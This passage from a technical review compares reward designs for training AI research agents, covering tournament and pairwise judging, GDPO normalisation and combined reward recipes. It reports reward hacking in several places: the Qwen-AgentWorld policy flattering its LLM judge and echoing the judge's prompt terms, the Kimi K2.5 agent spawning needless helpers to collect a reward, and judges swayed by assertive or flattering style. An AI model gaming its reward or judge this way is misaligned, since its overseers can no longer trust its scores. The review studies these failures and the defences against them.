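Comparing answers was enough to get nearly every report finished, even without showing the judge the research path. About 22 of the 39 points between GRPO and ArenaRL appear with Pref-GRPO, and the other 17 come with the tournament and letting the judge see the research path. It is still uncertain how much of the 22-point gain comes from comparing answers, because the baseline GRPO run did so badly.

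The evaluation also resembled ArenaRL's training, so the agent had in effect been trained for the test. Both were pairwise and used the same criteria, and Qwen3-Max, the training judge, was one of the two evaluators. Human verdicts matched those of the LLM evaluators in 73.9% of cases, which is reassuring but leaves plenty of room for a shared bias.

Two other results avoid most of this problem. On three writing benchmarks, where a judge scores each text separately, ArenaRL averaged 80.3, GRPO 73.6 and the imitation model 72.2. In the later paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored reports on DeepResearch Bench against reference reports. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO scored 34.1, and a version of ArenaRL trained without the imitation stage scored 37.6. ArenaRL's advantage carries over to another judge and another kind of test, but it is much smaller than the gap between 25.2% and 64.3% suggests.

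### Tournament-GRPO holds the set-up fixed

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Tournament-GRPO*. Every run used the same policy (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), DR Tulu's training questions, the same search tools and eight attempts per question. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a checklist of five to seven items for each question. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in every run, and the runs differed only in how they turned its verdicts into rewards.

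Their tournament has no seeding. It draws the attempts at random into pairs, and the judge picks a winner from each pair with the checklist in view. Every win earns a point, and the winners go on to the next round. A second version puts four attempts in each group and lets two advance. Because a good attempt may lose to an even better one in the first round, the whole tournament can run several times with new draws. The points from all the repeats determine the reward:

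**reward = (points − lowest points in the group) / (highest − lowest) + 1 if the format is correct**

One knockout tournament among eight attempts takes seven judge calls. The winner gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0. If all eight attempts have the correct format, the advantages for these four groups are +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83 respectively.

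Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 repeats with both group sizes, which makes ten tournament settings. These are the scores on DeepResearch Bench, where the untrained model gets 32.13:

| Source of the reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Checklist scores, added up | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Checklist scores, normalised per criterion (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
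| All-pairs comparison | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.15 | 51.81 |
| Tournament, worst and best setting | 41.17 to 52.28 | 46.04 to 55.09 |

The single overall score did worst, and its gains had disappeared after two epochs. Adding up the checklist scores did better, but all ten tournament settings beat it at that point.

The case for tournaments over the other two methods is weaker. Yang, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 4.52 points over what they call the strongest baseline, which is the difference between 55.09 and the all-pairs result. GDPO scored slightly higher than that baseline, so the gain should be 4.38. But they compare the best of ten tournament runs with a single run of each other method. The tournament runs averaged only about one point more than GDPO, and four of the ten settings scored below it.

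The scores also show no clear pattern as the number of repeats grows. With groups of four, two repeats gave 53.64, three gave 46.04 and eight gave 55.09. Each result comes from one training run, so much of this variation may be chance. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. With that much spread, the best of ten equally good settings would be nearly 5 points above the average, and the actual best is 3.3 points above it.

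The tournaments also did slightly better on average than the all-pairs contest, which ArenaRL had treated as an upper bound. This could be luck, or it could be due to how the rewards are spread. All-pairs win rates space the attempts evenly, much like ArenaRL's ranks, so they separate the worst reports as much as the best. A knockout without repeats gives the winner an advantage of +2.02, instead of the +1.53 it gets when rewards are evenly spaced, and gives the same reward to all four attempts that lose in the first round.

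### A second judge and other tests

Qwen2.5-72B was both the training judge and the evaluator for these scores, so the policies might have learned to produce what that particular model rates highly. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-30B rescore some of the agents from the end of the first epoch. The four knockout agents scored 38.6 to 43.1, ahead of all-pairs comparison at 35.5 and GDPO at 33.5, so their lead over the baselines was not only due to fitting the training judge.

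The order within each group changed, however. The method that adds up checklist scores fell from second place among the baselines to last, with 24.2. The best knockout setting was three repeats under the training judge but four under the new judge, so the training judge can't reliably identify the best setting. This check also didn't cover the second epoch, which produced the headline score of 55.09.

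Two further experiments support tournaments over plain scoring. With a 3B policy, the four tournament settings scored 45.9 to 48.9 after two epochs, against 41.7 for added checklist scores. With Qwen3-30B as both training judge and evaluator, the tournaments scored 49.3 to 55.8, against 47.7. Neither experiment included the closer competitors, GDPO and all-pairs comparison, so neither shows whether tournaments beat them.

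On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, the differences were much smaller. Agents trained with knockout tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, compared with 51.7 for all-pairs comparison, 50.6 for added checklist scores and 48.2 for GDPO.

Ranking also made training slower. The first epoch took 11.5 hours when the judge scored each report separately (averaged over five variants), 60 to 73 hours with one to four knockouts per question, and 89 hours when it compared all pairs. The number of judge calls accounts for little of the slowdown. One knockout needs seven calls, fewer than the eight needed to score every report once, yet training took five times as long. Each further knockout added seven calls but only three to five hours. Perhaps the better agents searched longer or wrote longer reports.

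### How GDPO rescues separate scores

GDPO matched all-pairs comparison after two epochs without comparing any reports. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed it at the chip company NVIDIA for training with several rewards at once. GRPO adds the rewards and normalises the total. GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

**advantage = sum over all rewards of (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

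A last step rescales these sums across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

Suppose two attempts are each scored on two yes-or-no criteria. If one attempt meets neither and the other meets one, GRPO gives them −1 and +1. If the second attempt meets both, GRPO still gives −1 and +1, because the division removes the size of the gap. In this second case, GDPO gives −2 and +2, so the attempt that meets both criteria is reinforced more strongly.

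With graded checklist scores, GDPO also changes how much each criterion counts. Suppose four reports score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for coverage but 0.56, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50 for evidence. GRPO adds the two scores, so the ranking follows coverage and evidence has little effect. GDPO gives both criteria the same influence. Here they rank the reports in opposite orders and cancel exactly, so all four reports get an advantage of zero.

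That is an improvement if the small differences in evidence are real, because GDPO then protects a quality that the sum would ignore. If they are noise, GDPO lets them offset a large, real difference in coverage. GDPO therefore shares the weakness that ArenaRL's developers found in GRPO, although random errors on six criteria partly cancel when GDPO adds them, which can't happen with a single overall score.

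The format reward may be another reason GDPO and the comparison methods did well. Suppose seven well-formatted reports get quality scores between 0.70 and 0.76, and an eighth breaks the format rules. If the trainers add 1 point to the quality score for correct format, the eighth report gets an advantage of about −2.6. The other seven get between about +0.3 and +0.5, so training reinforces the best and the worst of them almost equally. Tournament points and win rates spread quality over the full range from 0 to 1, and GDPO normalises quality separately from format, so differences in quality still affect the advantages in such a group.

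Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calls, mathematics and programming. On tool calls, they trained a 1.5B model five times with each method, and GDPO consistently reached higher rewards for both correctness and format. They found that weighting an important reward more heavily often fails if another reward is much easier to obtain. Giving the easier reward only after the harder one reached a threshold worked better. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent.

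### What a rank leaves out

A ranking can't show that all the attempts are bad. This limitation affects the update less than it seems to, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.

With these methods, developers can't use the reward to track whether the agent is improving. ArenaRL's rewards always average 0.5, however good the reports become, and Tournament-GRPO's depend on which attempts are compared with each other. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore used the reward curve only to check that the calculation was working, and had to test the agent on separate questions to see whether it was improving. Developers also need those tests to decide when to stop training, which matters when one setting can fall behind another between epochs.

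A rank also doesn't show how far apart two reports are in quality. In one logged training case, the task was to write a research methodology on poor sanitation in low-cost housing in South Africa. Two of the eight attempts proposed a plausible mix of surveys and interviews. One explained its choice of participants in more detail, and the other was less polished and contained the odd heading "Queenship and Reliability". The first got a tournament reward of 1 and the second got 0, the largest difference possible.

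Style also sways side-by-side comparisons more than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing answers side by side, and in about 9% when scoring them separately.

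They also tested answers that followed the instructions equally well, where a tie would be correct. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in Tournament-GRPO, gave such answers equal scores 88.0% of the time but declared a tie in only 7.3% of comparisons. The Tournament-GRPO prompt doesn't allow ties. A judge that looks harder for differences finds more of them, both relevant and irrelevant, and a policy can learn to produce the irrelevant ones. The second judge's scores suggest that this doesn't explain all of the gain in Tournament-GRPO, but both judges are language models and may favor a confident tone.

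Ranking and pairwise comparison can be used separately. *GOPO* (2026) ranks attempts by their ordinary reward-model scores and discards the size of the gaps between them. This needs no extra judge calls, but noisy scores still produce a noisy order. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, trains the judge on pairs so that it learns to notice small differences, then has it score each image separately. Scoring 16 images this way takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair would take 120.

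Developers still use comparisons when a reliable score is hard to define. *MindFlow* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, uses a tournament built around a reference idea, much like ArenaRL's, and subtracts a penalty for the resources used to produce each idea.

### Spreading the ranking over steps

ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO give every step of an attempt the same advantage. ArenaFlow, from September 2026, keeps ArenaRL's tournament but asks the judge for more than a winner. After each comparison, the judge also names the steps that contributed most to the victory, such as a search that found decisive evidence. A step gets more credit if the judge names it in several rounds, and later rounds count more because the opponents are stronger. ArenaFlow divides each step's credit by the highest in that attempt, so it lies between 0 and 1, and then calculates

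**advantage of a step = advantage of the attempt + max(advantage of the attempt, 0) × step credit**

In a group of 16, the overall winner has an advantage of +1.63. Its most important step gets twice that, +3.25, while steps the judge didn't name stay at +1.63. If an attempt has a negative advantage, all its steps keep that value. This prevents step credit from rewarding a poor attempt, but a good search in a losing attempt is still penalised, and a needless search in a winning attempt is still rewarded.

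The judge also writes down reusable strategies, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues call skills, from the winning attempts. One skill is to check recent claims against both academic papers and industry reports. For each new question, ArenaFlow adds the three most suitable skills to the agent's prompt. It drops a skill if, after at least five uses, the judge has credited it less often than the others on average.

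Removing one part at a time shows where the gain on travel planning comes from:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full ArenaFlow | 55.4% |
| Later rounds count no more than early ones | 51.1% |
| No step credit | 48.6% |
| No stored skills | 41.2% |
| ArenaRL, also without an imitation stage | 35.9% |

Step credit adds about 7 points and the stored skills add 14, so much of ArenaFlow's improvement comes from advice in the prompt rather than from a better reward. The step credit seems reasonably accurate. On 200 comparisons, the judge's choice of important steps matched human annotators' choices with an F1 score of 79.5%. It also adds little training time, because the judge names the steps during comparisons that the tournament needs anyway. In the published comparison, training took 82 minutes with ArenaFlow, 76 with ArenaRL, 57 when scoring each attempt separately and 122 when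 comparing all pairs.

On deep research, ArenaFlow won 69.1% of its comparisons, while ArenaRL trained in the same way won 54.7%. The original ArenaRL, which was first trained by imitation, won 64.3%. Nearly all of ArenaFlow's lead over that version is in the criteria for planning and searching, where ArenaFlow won 82.3% and the original ArenaRL won 72.9%. On the four criteria for the answer, the two were almost level, at 59.1% and 57.9%.

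## Training recipes that combine several rewards

A complete research agent has to answer short questions, write reports and make valid tool calls, and no single reward covers all three. Developers therefore combine several rewards, but they often publish the recipe without testing its parts.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an early example. The training tasks ranged from questions with a reference answer to open-ended tasks with a checklist. A language model graded both kinds, reasoning before it gave each verdict. OpenAI doesn't give the mix of tasks, say who wrote the checklists or report how any other design performed.

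The Chinese company Moonshot AI also chooses the reward by type of task. According to its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), fixed rules score tasks with a checkable solution, and LLM judges score general requests. For search agents, the company adds a judge's score to the checked result to cover qualities such as relevance and the right level of detail. The judges use several alternative checklists, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them. Moonshot AI doesn't publish how it weights the scores.

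### Correctness and little else

Two well-known agents from 2025 used much simpler rewards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that takes 23 steps per task on average. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the outcome, and in a correct rollout of T steps, earlier steps earn less:

**reward of step i = outcome × γ^(T − i)**

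With γ = 0.95, the reward for the first step is 0.63 in a correct rollout of 10 steps and 0.38 in one of 20, so training favours shorter rollouts. The discount applies only to correct rollouts, so failing quickly does not increase the reward. Moonshot AI does not report a run without the discount.

Alibaba trained its open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, with a plain 0/1 reward for correctness. It left out a format bonus because an earlier imitation stage had already taught the format. It also excluded some failed rollouts from the updates, such as those that hit the length limit before answering, because training on all failures could end in collapse. The paper reports this risk from preliminary experiments and gives no figures. As a side effect, an agent that keeps searching until it hits the length limit may receive no penalty for it.

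### Small terms around a checklist

Agents that write reports usually get a weighted sum. Zhu and colleagues published their weights for DeepRubric in June 2026, and two papers from September, *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) and *Dr.Credit* (2026), give more weight to the checklist:

| Recipe | Checklist | Citations | Format | Searching | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
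| DeepRubric | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Decomposed Subtasks | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Dr.Credit | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Two of the recipes treat report length in opposite ways. Dr.Credit rewards longer reports, up to a cap, while the Decomposed Subtasks recipe has an optional penalty for long ones, with a target of 6,000 characters. Dr.Credit uses the same reward weights for its new method and the baseline, so comparing the two doesn't test the choice of weights.

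The citation term has the clearest purpose, because an agent rewarded only for format and the final answer can earn full marks without using the evidence it retrieved (*Proof-of-Use*, 2025). In Dr.Credit, 40% of the citation score depends on whether the cited sources appear in the rollout, and 60% on whether they support the claims. The support score is the harmonic mean of how well a claim's sources support it together and the share that support it individually. Adding three irrelevant citations to one that fully supports a claim lowers this score from 1 to 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4, because the four still fully support the claim together but only one does so alone.

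The weights in the table can be misleading because GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group. A term's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary. Suppose eight reports have checklist scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one report gets 0 for format while the others get 1. With DeepRubric's weights, the weighted standard deviation is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the checklist and 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.066 for format, so the format term has more than twice the influence despite its smaller weight.

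### When every answer is wrong

The distortion is greatest when the main reward is the same for every rollout in the group. Suppose four rollouts all give a wrong answer, and two of them earn a format bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as if two of the four answers had been correct.

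A smaller bonus doesn't help, as the earlier example of a 0.01 formatting bonus showed. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows why algebraically for groups in which every answer gets the same score apart from the bonus. The bonus's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels unless the bonus is about as small as the constant that prevents division by zero.

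The bonus has less effect once one answer in the group is right. If the four rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65. The gap between a wrong answer with the bonus and one without it is only 0.22, compared with 2 before. But the larger effect is still common on hard questions, where groups often have no right answer.

This isn't always harmful, because a model that can't write a valid search call needs to learn that before anything else. A format bonus also stops affecting training once every rollout is well formed. The one that Wan and colleagues tried had almost no effect. A reward term for length or number of searches is riskier because it keeps varying between rollouts, so it would continue to shape the policy at full strength whenever every answer in a group is wrong.

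### SearchArt's format and turn terms

*SearchArt* (Mei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei Cloud, uses both kinds of term. The agent has 27 billion parameters, takes up to 100 turns during training, and earns

**reward = correctness + λ₁ × format + λ₂ × turns**

The training algorithm, DAPO, divides by the standard deviation, but it discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, so the example of four wrong answers can't occur. This works because the filter checks only correctness. A filter based on differences in total reward would keep such groups whenever the bonuses varied.

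In the remaining groups, the added terms compete with correctness. The turn term rewards searches of moderate length:

| Turns used, out of 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 to 70 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn reward | −0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

A correct answer after 5 turns gets a turn reward 1.75 lower than a wrong answer after 20 turns. If λ₂ were above about 0.57, the wrong answer would earn more in total, assuming both have valid tool calls. Mei and colleagues don't publish either weight. They reduce this risk by removing questions that a model could answer without searching, and the example searches for their search questions take 20 to 149 turns. But 21% of these examples take at least 80 turns, where the turn reward reaches zero and then becomes negative.

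The format term is 1 only if every tool call in the rollout is valid, so it implicitly penalizes long searches. If each call has a 99% chance of being valid, a rollout with 20 calls earns the format reward 82% of the time and one with 70 calls earns it 49% of the time, although both get the full turn reward.

Mei and colleagues found that many rollouts ran out of space because of repetitive searching, so they added a penalty rather than exclude those rollouts from training. But the published formula counts only turns, so a repeated search at turn 30 incurs no penalty.

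To score correctness, simple rules compare the answer with the reference, and an LLM judge decides if the rules are inconclusive. The rules can award a 1 but never a 0, so every wrong answer still reaches the judge. This reduces the number of judge calls but doesn't stop the judge from accepting a bad answer. Mei and colleagues therefore use a separate auditor to look for reward hacking, and they add new tricks to its instructions after each experiment. They accept an update only if the auditor catches at least 95% of planted cheats, raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of clean rollouts and passes two further checks.

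The finished agent scored 70.1 on BrowseComp, compared with 61.0 for the base model, and 52.6 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 44.7. These gains include the effect of the imitation stage, and Mei and colleagues didn't test the reward terms separately. The turn term doesn't seem to have shortened the longest searches. On BrowseComp, the 90th-percentile search length rose from 81 turns to 98.8, although the agent could clear its context and continue in these tests.

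### Keeping a bonus in proportion

**Rewarding only correct answers.** If a bonus requires a correct answer, the four wrong rollouts all get 0 and cause no update. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, found a similar condition more effective than changing the reward weights. Moonshot AI applies the idea to length in Kimi K2.5. In alternate phases of training, an answer that exceeds a token budget gets no reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier model, this cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance. Moonshot AI doesn't compare it with an unconditional budget, so it's unclear how much the condition itself helped.

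The original problem remains when all four answers in a group are correct. If two of them earn the bonus, the advantages are again +1 and −1. This may be acceptable for a term that rewards brevity, since questions the agent always gets right are good ones for learning to be brief.

**Making format a requirement.** *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives a badly formatted rollout −1 and any other rollout its F1 score, so a correct answer can't make up for a broken format. If four rollouts are all wrong, two are badly formatted and the other two share no words with the reference, the well-formatted two still get an advantage of +1 and the badly formatted two get −1. Strict requirements can also destabilise training. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) originally gave an otherwise good rollout zero reward if a single part was malformed, but switched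 to partial credit for the parts that worked.

GDPO, which normalises each reward term separately, doesn't solve the four-rollout problem by itself. Every rollout gets a correctness advantage of 0 and a format advantage of +1 or −1, so the sum is also +1 or −1. Applying the weights *after* normalisation helps, because a format weight of 0.1 then reduces the format advantages to +0.1 and −0.1.

Separate normalisation is more useful when both terms vary but one varies much more. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports this in image generation, where a reward for human preference and a checklist for faithfulness to the prompt had very different spreads. Training on either one alone made the other worse. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) also normalises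 its rewards separately, because format scores quickly reach their maximum and dilute the reward for accuracy. Under GRPO, though, a format score that every attempt earns has no effect, so the dilution must come from the occasional attempt that gets the format wrong.

RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the four wrong rollouts get advantages of only +0.07 and −0.07. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses RLOO to train an agent that researches with text and images over 75 turns. Tongyi DeepResearch and Kimi K2.5 also subtract the group's average without dividing.

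When the same model trains on several kinds of task, short questions can dominate training if scores aren't divided by their group's standard deviation. A group of reports with scores 0.02 apart then has far less influence than a question with both right and wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both on the same scale, but it also magnifies the noise in the judge's scores. Using a different reward for each type of task avoids adding unlike scores together, but developers still have to decide how much each type should count. Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot AI has published a comparison of this approach with a single reward for all tasks.

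**Fading the extra terms out.** Kimi K2.5 can delegate parts of a task to helper agents that work in parallel. Left alone, the main agent tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot AI added a reward for starting helpers. The agent could exploit this reward by starting many helpers without dividing the work sensibly, so another term rewards subtasks that the helpers complete. Moonshot AI reduces the weights of both terms to zero during training, so that only the result counts by the end. Accuracy and the use of parallel helpers both rose, but the published curves don't isolate the effect of fading the terms out.

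### Program checks alongside a judge

Some recipes add a second reward as a check on the main one. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates the environment an agent works in. Given a search query or a terminal command, it predicts what the search engine or computer would return. An LLM judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, for a total of 5 to 25 points. Some tasks also have a program that checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The Qwen Team combines the judge and the program in a ratio of 9 to 1.

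The policy learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The program checks give no credit for this. The Qwen Team also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the true output is predictable, and hid the policy's reasoning from the judge so that praise there couldn't affect the score.

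If the ratio describes a weighted sum, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points. Flattery that raised three of the five grades by one point each would add 2.7, so the check alone couldn't always cancel the gain. But the check varies more than its weight suggests. When half the predictions in a group pass, its weighted scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. The judge's weighted scores vary about as much if its totals have a standard deviation of 1.4 before weighting. The Qwen Team introduced the three defences together and doesn't report how much each one helped.

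It also tried two simpler rewards. For the first, the judge picked whether the new prediction or one from the untrained policy was closer to the real output. Training was slow because the yes-or-no signal was sparse and the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible. For the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and training barely improved the model. When a prediction is nearly identical to the real output, the judge has no sound basis for telling them apart. Training with the combined reward was stable, but the Qwen Team gives no scores for this comparison.

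Tasks with checkable answers can also improve the judge. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the model that grades open-ended work keeps training on the policy's latest attempts at such tasks. This is meant to help its judgement stay accurate as the policy changes, including on tasks that no program can check.
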